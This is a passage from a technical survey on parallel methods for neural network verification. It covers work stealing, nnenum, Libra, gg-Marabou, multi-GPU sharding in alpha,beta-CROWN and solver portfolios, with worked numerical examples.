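With work stealing, the search takes 7 seconds, a speedup of 2.9 and an efficiency of 0.71. The shared queue was faster only because accessing it took no time. If taking a subproblem from the queue also took one second, the search would last 9 seconds. If, in addition, the queue could serve only one worker at a time, the search would last at least 18 seconds, longer than under fixed assignment. After the first four subproblems, the workers have to fetch 16 from the queue, whereas work stealing needed only five steals.

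Marabou's solver calls run for seconds or minutes, while a queue operation takes far less than a second, so the shared queue adds negligible overhead. Work stealing is more useful when tasks are short or there are many workers.

### The work-stealing bound

Blumofe and Leiserson (1999), in *Scheduling Multithreaded Computations by Work Stealing*, proved how close work stealing comes to the ideal, using two quantities. The work, T₁, is the time one worker needs for the whole computation. The critical-path length, T∞, is the time an unlimited number of workers would need, given that some steps have to wait for others.

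In a search tree, T₁ is the total time for all subproblems. T∞ is the largest total time along any path from the root to a leaf, because a worker can't start on a child until its parent has been split. In the example, T₁ is 20 seconds and T∞ is 4 seconds, for the path D, D1, D11, D111. With p workers, the search takes at least T₁/p and at least T∞.

A schedule is greedy if no worker is idle while a task is ready. Any greedy schedule takes at most T₁/p + T∞, because in each second of the search either all p workers are busy or at least one is idle. All p workers can be busy for at most T₁/p seconds. When a worker is idle, the others must be processing every ready task, so the longest remaining path becomes one second shorter, which can happen for at most T∞ seconds. The bound for the example is 5 + 4 = 9 seconds, and the shared queue took 5.

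The greedy bound ignores the time that workers spend looking for tasks. Blumofe and Leiserson included this time and showed that the expected running time with work stealing is

T₁/p + O(T∞),

where O(T∞) stands for at most a constant multiple of T∞. In their algorithm, each worker takes the newest task from one end of its own list, and an idle worker, or "thief", takes the oldest task from the other end of someone else's. The thief chooses its victim at random and tries again if the victim's list is empty.

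The proof adds up the time spent by all p workers. They spend T₁ in total on computing, and the rest on trying to steal or waiting when several thieves choose the same victim. Blumofe and Leiserson showed that the next step on the critical path is always first or second in line to be stolen from some list, so a modest multiple of p random attempts is likely to reach it. Since the path has length T∞, the expected number of attempts is O(p × T∞). The expected waiting time is at most proportional to the number of attempts. Dividing the total time by p gives the bound.

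The speedup therefore stays close to p as long as T₁/T∞ is much larger than p. This ratio is only 5 in the example. If a tree had a million equally long subproblems and its longest path contained 40 of them, the ratio would be 25,000, so large search trees can in principle keep thousands of workers busy.

Stealing the oldest task also has a practical advantage, because that task is nearest the root and often has a large subtree below it. When worker 2 stole D2, for example, it got a subtree with seven subproblems. Each worker explores its own newest tasks first, which keeps the lists short. The memory needed is at most p times what one worker would need. Blumofe and Leiserson also built the algorithm into the programming language Cilk and found that T₁/p + T∞ accurately predicted programs' running times.

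### Where a verifier departs from the theorem

The theorem applies to a fixed set of tasks with fixed dependencies, regardless of the order in which workers run them. Many verifiers, however, generate different computations from the same input. Blumofe and Leiserson note that some programs do this, but they leave aside how a computation is generated.

On a SAT query, the search ends when a worker finds a violation, so the number of subproblems depends on which branches the workers explore first. T₁ therefore applies only to one particular run. A fast parallel run may have done much less work than the sequential run, and a slow one may have done more.

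Time limits can also change the tree on an UNSAT query. Suppose Marabou allows 5 seconds for a subproblem that takes 4.9 seconds on an otherwise idle machine. If other workers compete for memory and slow the solver down slightly, the call times out and Marabou creates four new subproblems. Sharing findings between branches causes a similar problem, because the splits on one branch depend on when findings arrive from another. The bound still applies to the tree that a given run produced, but it can't predict the run time with p workers from a measurement with one.

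### Star sets and nnenum

Exact path enumeration comes much closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions. It passes the whole input set through the network one neuron at a time and splits the set wherever a neuron could be either active or inactive. The toy network from the first section has only two paths, because splitting on its first hidden neuron also determines whether the second is active. At the end, the verifier checks whether any resulting output set overlaps the forbidden set.

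The method needs a way to store sets that makes these operations cheap. A star set has the form

{c + Gα : α ∈ P},

where c is a vector, G is a matrix and P is a region bounded by linear constraints. A linear layer changes only c and G. A split adds one constraint to P. Both steps are exact, and once two sets have separated, neither depends on the other.

In *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, Tran, Musau and colleagues (2019) designed earlier exact methods for parallel platforms. They stored sets as polyhedra and implemented the methods in NNV, a MATLAB toolbox. They report that NNV computed the exact output sets of ACAS Xu networks as unions of tens to hundreds of polyhedra. *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* describes a version that uses star sets and processes the network layer by layer. The exact output of each layer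 is a union of stars, so several cores can process different stars at once. The first layers may produce too few stars to occupy every core. If all cores must finish a layer before any starts the next, they also wait for the slowest star at every layer.

*Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* (Bak, Tran and colleagues, 2020) presents nnenum, a tool that avoids waiting between layers. It stores each task as a layer number, a neuron number and a set, so any thread can continue from that point. Each thread keeps its own tasks and periodically publishes how many it has. If one thread runs out, the others push some of their tasks to a shared queue. Bak and colleagues call this work stealing, but the busy threads give tasks away, so the proof for random stealing doesn't cover it directly. The two methods do share their main advantage, which is that no tasks move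 while every thread is busy.

In this method, whether to split depends only on the set, not on the time or the number of threads, so every schedule explores the same paths on an UNSAT query. Bak and colleagues measured the scaling on ACAS Xu network 4-2 with the second property, which has 484,555 paths. One thread on a laptop took 655 seconds, and a server with 48 cores took about 15. The server was also the faster machine, so the ratio of 44 doesn't measure the effect of parallelism alone. Until all physical cores were in use, doubling the number of cores on either machine roughly halved the runtime. Hyperthreading, which runs two threads on one core, added comparatively little. Even with every core busy, about 90% of the time went into propagating sets and the rest into managing shared data.

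The same experiments include all 180 queries for the first four ACAS Xu properties, with a limit of ten minutes each. On the laptop, which had six physical cores, nnenum solved 166 queries with one thread and all 180 with twelve. With one thread, it solved 31 of the queries for the first property, all UNSAT. Using twelve threads reduced the total time for those 31 from 8,333 to 1,757 seconds, a speedup of 4.7. The efficiency is 0.40 counting the twelve threads as workers and 0.79 counting the six cores.

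Parallelism explains only part of nnenum's advantage over NNV. On the ninth property, both tools explored 338,600 paths, but NNV took 12,576 seconds and nnenum took 88. If the threads contributed a factor of about 5, the remaining factor of almost 30 must come from less computation on each path or from the software itself. For example, nnenum keeps a rough outer approximation of each star and often uses it to determine a neuron's phase without solving a linear program.

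Path enumeration works best on networks with few paths. Bak and colleagues ran it on image networks with thousands of neurons, and it worked if the allowed change to the image was small enough. They still considered it the wrong approach for such networks because the number of paths soon becomes too large. nnenum has since added faster approximate methods that can avoid some enumeration. Its entry in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) combined several levels of approximation with parallel phase splitting. Two years later it took part in ten benchmarks, still on ordinary processors, according to *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024).

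### How large a task should be

Transferring a task between workers takes time, so tasks should not be too small. On the laptop, nnenum needed about 1.4 milliseconds per path. If each path were a separate task and every transfer took 1 millisecond, only 57% of the time would go into useful work. With 1,000 paths per task, the figure would be 99.9%. Tasks should not be too large either, because one worker may start a long task just as the others run out of work.

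*Vertex-based reachability analysis for verifying ReLU deep neural networks* (2023) describes a program that represents sets by their corner points. Two of its procedures run a separate thread for each corner, with a pool that limits the number of threads running at once to the number the machine supports. The developers left the other procedures sequential because the overhead of running them in parallel was too large for the time saved. Adding threads made the two parallel procedures faster, but by less than the ideal amount. The developers attribute the gap to an uneven distribution of work, which left some threads waiting for others to finish.

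Marabou divides a task only when its time runs out. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (Urban, Christakis and colleagues, 2019) instead limits the size of tasks in advance. It concerns networks that classify people, for example for credit approval. Such a network is causally fair if changing a sensitive input, such as age, never changes the classification while the other inputs stay the same. The paper's tool, Libra, looks for regions where this holds and regions where it doesn't.

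Libra begins with a quick pass over the input space. For each box of inputs, it computes simple ranges and counts the unstable neurons. If the network can give only one classification in the box, the box is fair. If at most U neurons are unstable, the box is ready for the exact analysis. Otherwise, Libra cuts the box and tries again. If the new sides would be shorter than a minimum length L, it sets the box aside instead. Libra cuts only along non-sensitive inputs, so two applicants who differ only in age stay in the same box.

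Urban and colleagues work through an example network with four hidden neurons and two inputs, the credit amount and the applicant's age, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They set U to 2 and L to 0.25. On the whole input space, all four neurons are unstable, so Libra cuts the range of amounts in half. For amounts up to 0.5, three neurons are always active and only one is unstable, so this box is ready. The upper half still has four unstable neurons, so Libra cuts it again. Between 0.5 and 0.75, two neurons are always active and two are unstable, so this box is also ready. Between 0.75 and 1, too many neurons are unstable and the box is already at the minimum length, so Libra leaves it out and continues with the remaining 75% of the input space.

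The next step groups the boxes by their activation patterns, which record the neurons with settled phases. The two active neurons in the second box are also active in the first, so one exact analysis that assumes only those two phases can cover both boxes. The analysis works backwards from each possible classification to the inputs that produce it, then checks whether two applicants who request the same amount can receive different answers. It proves that the first box is fair and finds bias in the second for amounts between 0.54 and 0.75, or 21% of the input space.

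Libra can analyse different groups on different workers without any communication, which is why Urban and colleagues call the method perfectly parallel. The workers may still finish at different times, because the limit U allows up to 2^U phase combinations for a pattern but some analyses may need far fewer. Grouping saves repeated work but leaves fewer tasks to share out. In the example only one group remains, so a second worker would be idle during the exact analysis. Unlike Marabou, which keeps dividing difficult parts, Libra gives no answer for the boxes it sets aside until the user allows a larger U or a smaller L.

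### Detecting the end of a search

A parallel search can detect that no work is left, either in the queue or with a busy worker, by counting the subproblems that are still open. Closing a subproblem reduces the count by one, and splitting one into N parts increases it by N − 1. The answer is UNSAT when the count reaches zero. In the shared-queue example, the count starts at 4 and is 4, 4, 8, 4 and 0 at the end of seconds one to five.

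When a worker splits a subproblem, it has to update the count of unsolved subproblems in a single step. If it first subtracted one for the old subproblem and then added the new ones, another worker could read zero in between and wrongly report UNSAT. A crash is less dangerous because the crashed worker's subproblem stays in the count, so the search can't return UNSAT until another worker has solved it.

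Once one worker finds a violation, the others have to stop. If they check for a stop signal only between tasks, a Marabou worker could continue for the rest of its time budget, which can be several minutes. It is better to check inside the solver's loop or to end the other processes from outside.

The gain on SAT queries is hard to predict, as nnenum's laptop times for the second ACAS Xu property show. All five queries below are SAT.

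| Network | One thread (s) | Twelve threads (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1-3 | 26 | 21 |
| 1-6 | 175 | 19 |
| 2-9 | 94 | 2 |
| 3-6 | 2 | 5 |
| 5-9 | 61 | 1 |

On networks 2-9 and 5-9, the speedup is well above 12 because the extra threads started on other branches and found a violation long before the single thread did. On network 3-6, twelve threads were slower than one, probably because they shared six cores. The UNSAT queries suggest that each thread then ran at only about 40% of the speed of a lone thread, so a violation that a lone thread reaches in 2 seconds would take about 5, unless another thread found one sooner.

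### gg-Marabou

Marabou's usual parallel mode runs on a single machine, so it can't use more workers than the machine supports threads. Wu and colleagues removed this limit with gg-Marabou, which runs Split-and-Conquer on gg, a platform that can distribute a computation over cloud services.

A gg program consists of tasks that read and write files and a graph of which tasks need the results of others. In gg-Marabou, each task is one of Split-and-Conquer's solver calls. It returns either an answer or, if it times out, an addition to the graph with new tasks for the parts of its subproblem. The platform must run these new tasks before it has a result for the original one. The graph therefore replaces the shared queue and also records which tasks are unfinished.

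The tasks can run as processes on one computer or on AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs short programs on request, so users don't have to rent and set up machines. Wu and colleagues compared ordinary multithreaded Marabou, gg on a local machine and gg on Lambda. The two local versions used 4 to 16 workers, and the Lambda version used 4 to 1,000.

For the test, they chose five of the hardest UNSAT queries on ACAS Xu that Marabou could solve in less than two hours with four cores. They ran each query three times on Lambda at each number of workers and took the median, because network delays varied between runs. All versions split on input ranges, with an initial time limit of 5 seconds and a budget factor of 1.5. The number of parts after a timeout depended on the number of workers p:

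N = 2^⌊(5 + log₂ p)/3⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. This gives 4 parts for four workers, 8 for sixteen and 16 for a thousand.

With the same number of workers, all three versions took about the same time, so gg added little overhead. On Lambda, the mean running time fell at a steady rate up to more than a hundred workers. It then leveled off, but by that point the queries took only a few minutes.

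The choice of N affects how quickly the workers become busy. Suppose the search starts with the undivided query and every early call times out. With N = 4, creating 1,024 tasks takes five rounds, or 5 + 7.5 + 11.25 + 16.9 + 25.3 = 66 seconds. With N = 16, three rounds create 4,096 tasks in 24 seconds. Until then, most of the 1,000 workers are idle. Dividing the query into many parts at the start would shorten this phase.

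These time limits also lengthen the critical path. A subproblem that appears after six successive timeouts can't start until 104 seconds into the search, however many workers are available. This wait, network delays and uneven tasks could each contribute to the flattening, but the experiment does not separate their effects.

Some flattening was almost inevitable because Wu and colleagues selected only queries that took less than two hours on four cores, or less than eight hours of CPU time. If the total CPU time stayed the same, 100 workers would finish each query in less than five minutes, and 1,000 workers would finish it in less than 29 seconds, which is hardly longer than the 24 seconds it can take to create enough tasks. The selection rule excluded queries that needed 1,000 hours of CPU time, which might well have kept all 1,000 workers busy.

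The experiment also does not show how common such scaling is, because it used only five queries from one benchmark. All five concern networks with the same architecture, and their mean can depend heavily on the slowest query. None has a SAT answer, so the results do not include the lucky or unlucky searches seen with nnenum. Because N changes with the number of workers, the search trees may also have differed between the points on the curve. Above all, the experiment used only input splitting, which had done badly on networks with hundreds of inputs. Wu and colleagues left scaling phase splitting to large numbers of workers for future work.

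## Splitting the work across several GPUs

Each worker in gg-Marabou solved one subproblem at a time on an ordinary processor. A graphics processing unit (GPU) applies the same operation to large arrays of numbers at once, so a single GPU can bound thousands of subproblems together. Adding more GPUs can shorten the search if each one takes its own subproblems. The GPUs can also divide the network's matrices between them, which reduces the memory each one needs but doesn't necessarily make the search faster.

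### How one GPU bounds a batch

Early branch-and-bound verifiers usually solved a linear program for each subproblem, which is difficult to do efficiently on a GPU. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) replaced most of these programs with linear bound propagation, which consists mainly of matrix multiplications. On one GPU, its verifier was about ten times as fast as existing linear-programming methods.

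In the toy network from the first section, linear limits on a and b were enough to prove y ≥ −4 without a split. The bounding method CROWN combines such limits on larger networks. It keeps their coefficients in a matrix and multiplies the matrix by each layer's weights in turn, from the output back to the input. The solver stacks the coefficient matrices for a batch of subproblems and multiplies them all by the same weights.

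*Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) gives a typical search loop. Unlike ordinary branch and bound, the loop splits n open subproblems at a time and bounds all 2n children together. One GPU can process tens of thousands of subproblems at once, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

Splitting on a neuron's phase adds a constraint that simple bound propagation can't use. *Closing the Loop* explains that β-CROWN includes the constraint by giving each split a multiplier β. Suppose an output is at least 1 + s, where s is the value entering a neuron and lies between −4 and 4. Without the split, the output's lower bound is −3. In the subproblem where the neuron is active, s is at least zero, so subtracting βs for any β ≥ 0 can't raise the expression. The lower bound 1 + s − βs is therefore still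 valid, and with β = 1 it equals 1 for every s. The solver can adjust the multipliers of a whole batch at once, without a linear program.

Memory limits batch size. *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (2023) notes that storing linear coefficients takes more memory than storing plain ranges, in proportion to the number of inputs. Networks with many inputs or very large hidden layers are therefore hard to handle on a GPU.

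### Giving each GPU its own subproblems

Several verifiers for few-pixel attacks distribute subproblems across GPUs. In these attacks, an attacker can change a few pixels in an image by any amount. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels, too many to check one by one.

The verifiers reduce this number with covering designs. Suppose an attacker may change any two of pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8, which gives six pairs. Each pair appears in at least one of the groups {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}, so if the network is robust to changes within each group, it is robust to changes in any of the six pairs. Each group is a separate subproblem, so different GPUs can work on different groups. If the proof for a group fails, the solver divides that group into smaller ones.

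CoVerD, the verifier in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), assigns the groups to eight GPUs in turn, and each GPU works through its own share. The assignment is fixed, with no work stealing, but assigning many groups in turn makes a very uneven division of the work less likely. The reported speedups compare CoVerD with an earlier verifier, not with CoVerD on fewer GPUs.

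*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer verifier and compares it with CoVerD+top-t-GP, a successor to CoVerD with tighter bounds. Both verifiers ran on a server with four GPUs. FocusBranch bounds subproblems in batches, which CoVerD+top-t-GP cannot do. Deng and colleagues then repeated much of the experiment on one GPU, with a batch size of one and one worker of each kind. The table shows how many of 1,386 queries on 11 networks each tool proved within 1,800 seconds when an attacker could change up to five or six pixels.

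| Tool | Four GPUs | One GPU, no batches |
|---|---|---|
| FocusBranch | 1,008 | 425 |
| CoVerD+top-t-GP | 506 | 350 |

Without parallelism, FocusBranch slowed down more than CoVerD+top-t-GP because it lost batching as well as three GPUs. It also planned its search from fewer samples. On the convolutional networks, FocusBranch was 11.5 times as fast as CoVerD+top-t-GP with parallelism but only 1.1 times as fast without it. Deng and colleagues attribute most of that difference to batching.

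They don't report a separate speedup for the number of GPUs, but two of their results allow a rough estimate for CoVerD+top-t-GP. On one network with a limit of six pixels, it proved 19 queries with either one or four GPUs, taking an average of 124.7 seconds with one and 33.1 seconds with four. On another network, it proved two queries with either number of GPUs, averaging 1,246.6 seconds with one and 328.5 seconds with four. In both cases, four GPUs were about 3.8 times as fast as one, an efficiency of about 0.95.

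This estimate assumes that the tool proved the same queries each time. The one-GPU run also had fewer workers for the exact solver that handles the last unsolved cases, though the tools may rarely need that solver. Results vary between runs because measured running times influence how the tools divide their subproblems. When Deng and colleagues repeated one single-GPU test, CoVerD+top-t-GP proved 12 queries instead of 18, and FocusBranch proved 18 instead of 15.

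### Dividing the network's matrices

Distributing subproblems normally requires every GPU to hold the whole network. A hidden layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs needs about 4 GB for its weights alone. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) took two methods of dividing weight matrices from the training of large models and adapted them to the software behind α,β-CROWN. All the experiments used two GPUs.

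Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the calculation. In the toy network, GPU 1 would hold neuron a and GPU 2 neuron b. Each can compute its neuron's range from the inputs. GPU 1 computes the bound −a ≥ −(x₁ + x₂)/2 − 2, and GPU 2 computes −b ≥ (x₁ + x₂)/2 − 2. They then exchange and add their coefficients and constants, which gives y ≥ −4 as before. In a larger network, the GPUs exchange these partial sums once for each pair of layers.

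Fully sharded data parallelism, or full sharding, divides only the storage of the weights. In the toy network, GPU 1 stores the first row of weights, (1, 1), and GPU 2 stores the second, (−1, −1). Before processing the layer, each GPU sends its row to the other. Both then do the whole calculation and delete the row they received.

| On each of two GPUs | Tensor parallelism | Full sharding |
|---|---|---|
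| Weights stored between layers | half of each matrix | half of each matrix |
| Weights needed to process a layer | half of that layer's matrix | all of that layer's matrix |
| Coefficient matrices | half | all |
| Calculation | about half | all |
| Data exchanged | partial sums, once per pair of layers | missing weights, at every layer |

Vorobyov and Ilyushin rejected a third method, pipeline parallelism, which places different layers on different GPUs. CROWN's backward pass must go through every layer, and they argue that sending weights between GPUs at each step would cancel the benefit.

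They estimate peak memory for a network with d layers, each h neurons wide, on P GPUs. If C coefficient matrices are in memory at once, a single GPU holds about (d + C)h² numbers. Tensor parallelism reduces this to (d + C)h²/P on each GPU, and full sharding to (d/P + 1 + C)h². With d = 4 and C = 2, a single GPU holds 6h² numbers. On two GPUs, each holds 3h² with tensor parallelism and 5h² with full sharding. On eight, each holds 0.75h² and 3.5h², respectively. Full sharding cannot go below 3h² per GPU in this example, because each GPU still needs one complete weight matrix and both coefficient matrices.

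### Half the memory, but looser bounds

Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested tensor parallelism on a network with 4,096 inputs, one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and one output. With a batch of 2,048 inputs, peak memory fell from 26,826 MB on one GPU to 13,513 MB on each of two. This is slightly more than half because both GPUs have to store some of the same data, such as the inputs. Each GPU had 48 GB of memory, so one would have been enough for this network.

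Tensor parallelism has a drawback in deeper networks. CROWN needs the range of inputs to each hidden neuron before it can choose the lines that bound that neuron's ReLU. Calculating these ranges accurately in the divided layers would require many more exchanges between the GPUs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin therefore use less accurate interval bounds there, the plain layer-by-layer ranges from the first section.

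They show what this loses with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1:

y₁ = x₁ + x₂
y₂ = x₁ − x₂
z = y₁ + y₂

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives z = 2x₁, so z lies between −2 and 2. Interval bounds correctly place y₁ and y₂ between −2 and 2, but then treat them as independent. They allow both to equal 2, which is impossible because y₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and y₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1. The resulting range for z is −4 to 4, twice the true width.

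The error can grow exponentially with depth. Suppose each further layer takes the sum and the difference of the previous layer's two values. After four layers, the true range is −4 to 4, but the interval bounds give −16 to 16.

The next table shows the largest differences from the single-GPU bounds on three networks that classify handwritten digits.

| Hidden layers of 256 neurons | Pairs of divided layers | Lower bound | Upper bound |
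|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.00000006 | 0.00000006 |
| 4 | 2 | 5.64 | 3.98 |
| 6 | 3 | 792 | 750 |

All the bounds remained sound, meaning the wider ranges still contained the true ones. A solver using these bounds can't prove a false property, but it may fail to prove a true one without many more splits. It is unlikely to prove much about a classifier with a bound that is too low by 792, so saving memory this way could make the search much slower.

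### Identical bounds with full sharding

Full sharding gave bounds bitwise identical to those from a single GPU in all eight of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's tests. Each GPU assembles the original weight matrix and performs the same operations in the same order as a single GPU would, so the rounding errors are the same.

On networks at least 4,096 neurons wide, full sharding reduced peak memory by 34% to 39%:

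| Width | Layers | One GPU (MB) | Each of two GPUs (MB) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 4 | 3,800 | 2,527 | 34% |
| 8,192 | 4 | 14,759 | 9,782 | 34% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 16,726 | 10,232 | 39% |

For networks up to 1,024 neurons wide, the savings were negligible.

Dividing the weights can explain only part of these savings. Four weight matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 numbers take about 270 MB at four bytes per number, so halving their storage would save about 135 MB, but the first row of the table shows a reduction of 1,273 MB. Vorobyov and Ilyushin's formula predicts savings of only 12% to 21% for four layers. They attribute the rest to overheads in the single-GPU run, including fragmented memory, which full sharding partly avoids. Better memory management might therefore achieve some of the same savings on one GPU.

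The same applies to memory use before bounding begins, which fell by 82% to 90% on these wide networks. Dividing the weights between two GPUs can save at most half. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute the rest of the reduction to extra buffers that the software normally creates while setting up the network.

### The false 27-fold advantage

In early runs of branch and bound, full sharding and the single-GPU mode processed different workloads, so full sharding's apparent 27-fold advantage came from an unfair comparison. The single-GPU mode automatically enlarged its batches and discarded some subproblems partway through each round. Vorobyov and Ilyushin had turned these features off for full sharding, where the GPUs have to stay synchronized to exchange weights.

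To correct this, they added an option called force_synchronous, which makes the single-GPU mode follow the same procedure. It fixes the batch size and turns off early stopping and the discarding of subproblems within a round. They then ran both modes for exactly ten rounds on the digit classifier with six hidden layers.

| Batch size | Subproblems processed | One GPU, peak (MB) | Full sharding, peak per GPU (MB) |
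|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 6,236 | 211.7 | 215.7 |
| 4,096 | 49,888 | 1,537.3 | 1,541.4 |

The advantage disappeared, and full sharding needed about 4 MB more per GPU. Increasing the batch size eightfold raised peak memory about sevenfold, so memory comparisons have to use the same batch size. The corrected test is fair, but it doesn't show how α,β-CROWN performs in normal use, where the features that force_synchronous disables are available.

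### What fills the memory during the search

The weights of this classifier take up only about 1.5 MB. Most of the memory holds variables that the solver adjusts to tighten its bounds. For an unstable ReLU neuron, any line αt with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below the ReLU curve max(0, t). α-CROWN searches for the slopes α that give the tightest bound on the output. The best slopes differ between subproblems, so each subproblem in the batch needs its own set, while all can share the same weights.

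The measurements above imply that each additional subproblem takes about 0.37 MB, so four need roughly as much memory as all the network's weights. One slope for each of the 1,536 hidden neurons would take only 6 KB, but the solver stores separate slopes for different layers and output conditions. With 4,096 subproblems in a batch, the slopes take up about 1.5 GB, and the weights account for less than 0.1% of peak memory.

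Vorobyov and Ilyushin found the same pattern in other types of network. A small transformer with 0.3 MB of weights needed 1,020 MB on each GPU with or without sharding. On a medium-sized image classifier for the CIFAR-100 dataset, full sharding reduced peak memory only from 960 to 930 MB per GPU.

A larger CIFAR-100 classifier had about 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of slopes. Full sharding slightly increased its peak memory, from 4,611 to 4,642 MB per GPU. The solver returned UNSAT, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe as the first complete verification result with full sharding for a convolutional network from the verification competition. The solver also proved the property on one GPU. The sharded run shows that full sharding works on this type of network, but it doesn't test the search, because α-CROWN proved the property before any splitting began.

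Vorobyov and Ilyushin report no run times. When the network fits on one GPU, full sharding will probably be slower than using that GPU alone, because each GPU does the whole calculation and also has to wait for weights. Tensor parallelism divides the calculation, but it adds communication and can make the search tree larger.

For future work, they propose dividing the slopes between GPUs and, separately, distributing subproblems to save time. Distributing the subproblems would also divide the slopes, since each GPU would store only the slopes for its share of the batch. Dividing the weights as well would mainly help with networks too large to fit on one GPU. If only the slopes are too large, the solver can instead use a smaller batch on one GPU and take more rounds to finish.

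## Solver portfolios and choosing a solver for each query

Splitting divides one search between workers, whereas a portfolio helps when its solvers or solver settings are slow on different queries. For example, of two ACAS Xu queries in the 2026 competition, nnenum was slow on one and α,β-CROWN was slow on the other.

### Three ways to use a portfolio

A parallel portfolio runs all its solvers on a query at once and stops them as soon as one finds an answer. A fixed schedule runs the solvers one after another, with the same time limits for every query. Per-query selection examines each query and then runs the solver that is expected to be fastest.

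Take three invented solvers and four queries, with running times in seconds on one core:

| Query | X | Y | Z | Fastest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 200 | 60 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| 3 | 300 | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 4 | 150 | 400 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 480 | 645 | 300 | 105 |

Lindauer, van Rijn and Kotthoff (2018), in *The Algorithm Selection Competitions 2015 and 2017*, judge selectors against two baselines. The single best solver is the one with the best overall result on a set of training queries. Here it is Z, with 300 seconds, although Z is the fastest on only one query. The virtual best solver is an imaginary selector that always picks the fastest member and needs no time to choose. It takes 105 seconds. The share of the gap between them that a selector closes is

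(single best − selector) / (single best − virtual best).

A perfect selector scores 1, and one that does no better than Z scores 0. Suppose a selector spends 2 seconds examining each query and picks the fastest solver for three of the four. If it wrongly chooses X for query 2, the total is 128 seconds and it closes 88% of the gap. If it instead wrongly chooses Y for query 4, the total is 463 seconds, longer than always using Z would take. Counting correct choices is therefore a poor way to judge a selector, because some mistakes add much more time than others.

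A fixed schedule could run X for 10 seconds, then Y for 40, then Z until it finishes. The four queries would then take 10, 15, 50 and 100 seconds. The 10- and 40-second limits fit the queries in the table exactly, so the schedule would probably do worse on new queries.

| Method | Cores | Wall-clock time (s) | CPU time (s) | Share of CPU gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z alone | 1 | 300 | 300 | 0% |
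| Fixed schedule | 1 | 175 | 175 | 64% |
| Selector, wrong on query 2 | 1 | 128 | 128 | 88% |
| Selector, wrong on query 4 | 1 | 463 | 463 | −84% |
| Parallel portfolio | 3 | 105 | 315 | −8% |
| Virtual best solver | 1 | 105 | 105 | 100% |

If starting and stopping solvers takes no time, the parallel portfolio matches the virtual best solver in wall-clock time. It uses slightly more CPU time than Z alone, because it keeps three cores busy throughout the search. Someone with a batch of queries could instead run Z on a different query on each core and finish all four in 110 seconds, almost as fast as the portfolio. The better selector, used the same way, would finish in 64 seconds. A parallel portfolio makes most sense for a single urgent query. On query 1, for example, it takes 10 seconds and Z takes 60.

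A portfolio returns one member's answer, so the answer is correct if every member is sound. A parallel portfolio is also complete if at least one member is. But a single unsound member can make the portfolio's answer wrong, because if it wrongly answers UNSAT before the others finish, the portfolio returns that answer. Solvers do give wrong answers in practice. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) left one tool out of an analysis of the 2022 competition partly because it had produced a substantial number of incorrect results.

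### Copies of one solver with different random seeds

The simplest parallel portfolio runs p copies of one randomised solver, each with its own seed, the number that determines its random choices. Extra copies can help only if the running time depends on the seed.

Suppose the running time is exponentially distributed with mean m, so the probability that a copy is still running after t seconds is e^(−t/m). The portfolio is still running only if all p copies are. If the seeds are independent, the probability of this is

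(e^(−t/m))^p = e^(−pt/m).

This is again an exponential distribution, with mean m/p. The speedup is p, so the efficiency is 1 and the expected CPU time stays the same. The chance that such a solver finishes in the next second does not depend on how long it has already run, so ten independent runs in parallel produce a first answer ten times as fast on average.

If the running time is the same for every seed, all copies finish together and the extra ones are useless.

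Many solvers also have a fixed start-up cost. If every copy needs s seconds of preparation before an exponential search with mean m, the speedup is

(s + m) / (s + m/p),

which can never exceed 1 + m/s. With 10 seconds of preparation and a mean search of 90 seconds, ten copies give a speedup of 5.3 and a hundred give 9.2. No number of copies can reach 10.

Speedups can also exceed p. Suppose half of all seeds lead to an answer in 1 second and the other half in 1,000 seconds. One copy takes 500.5 seconds on average. Four copies are all slow only one time in sixteen, so they take 63.4 seconds on average, a speedup of 7.9. However, a single worker that restarts with a new seed after every second would need only 2 seconds on average, so the large speedup is mostly due to a bad baseline.

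In Marabou 2.0's portfolio mode, the randomness comes from DeepSoI, the procedure that replaced Reluplex. At each node of the search tree, DeepSoI looks for a satisfying assignment partly by taking random steps. On a SAT query, some seeds may lead to a violating input early, so the exponential model could be a reasonable approximation.

On an UNSAT query, a copy can finish only by closing an entire search tree. The seed can still affect the size of the tree, because DeepSoI also influences which neurons Marabou splits on. Suppose the running times are spread evenly between 80 and 120 seconds. The fastest of eight copies then takes 84.4 seconds on average, compared with 100 for one copy, which is a speedup of 1.2 and an efficiency of 0.15. Splitting the query can in principle do much better, since each worker then has less to prove. In portfolio mode, every copy also spends time at start-up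 preprocessing the same query.

Running times should differ more between methods than between runs of one method with different seeds. Marabou can also pass a query to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program. Wu and colleagues added this option because Gurobi and Marabou's own search can do well on different queries. In 2024 they were still developing an interface for richer portfolios.

### How well verifiers complement one another

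In the 2020 experiment on 680 queries, Wu and colleagues computed two virtual best solvers. One used the best of six Marabou configurations for each query, and the other chose from those six plus Neurify. The second solved significantly more queries, even though Neurify alone had solved fewer than Marabou's best configuration. Running this larger portfolio in parallel would take 49 cores, one for sequential Marabou and eight for each of the other six solvers.

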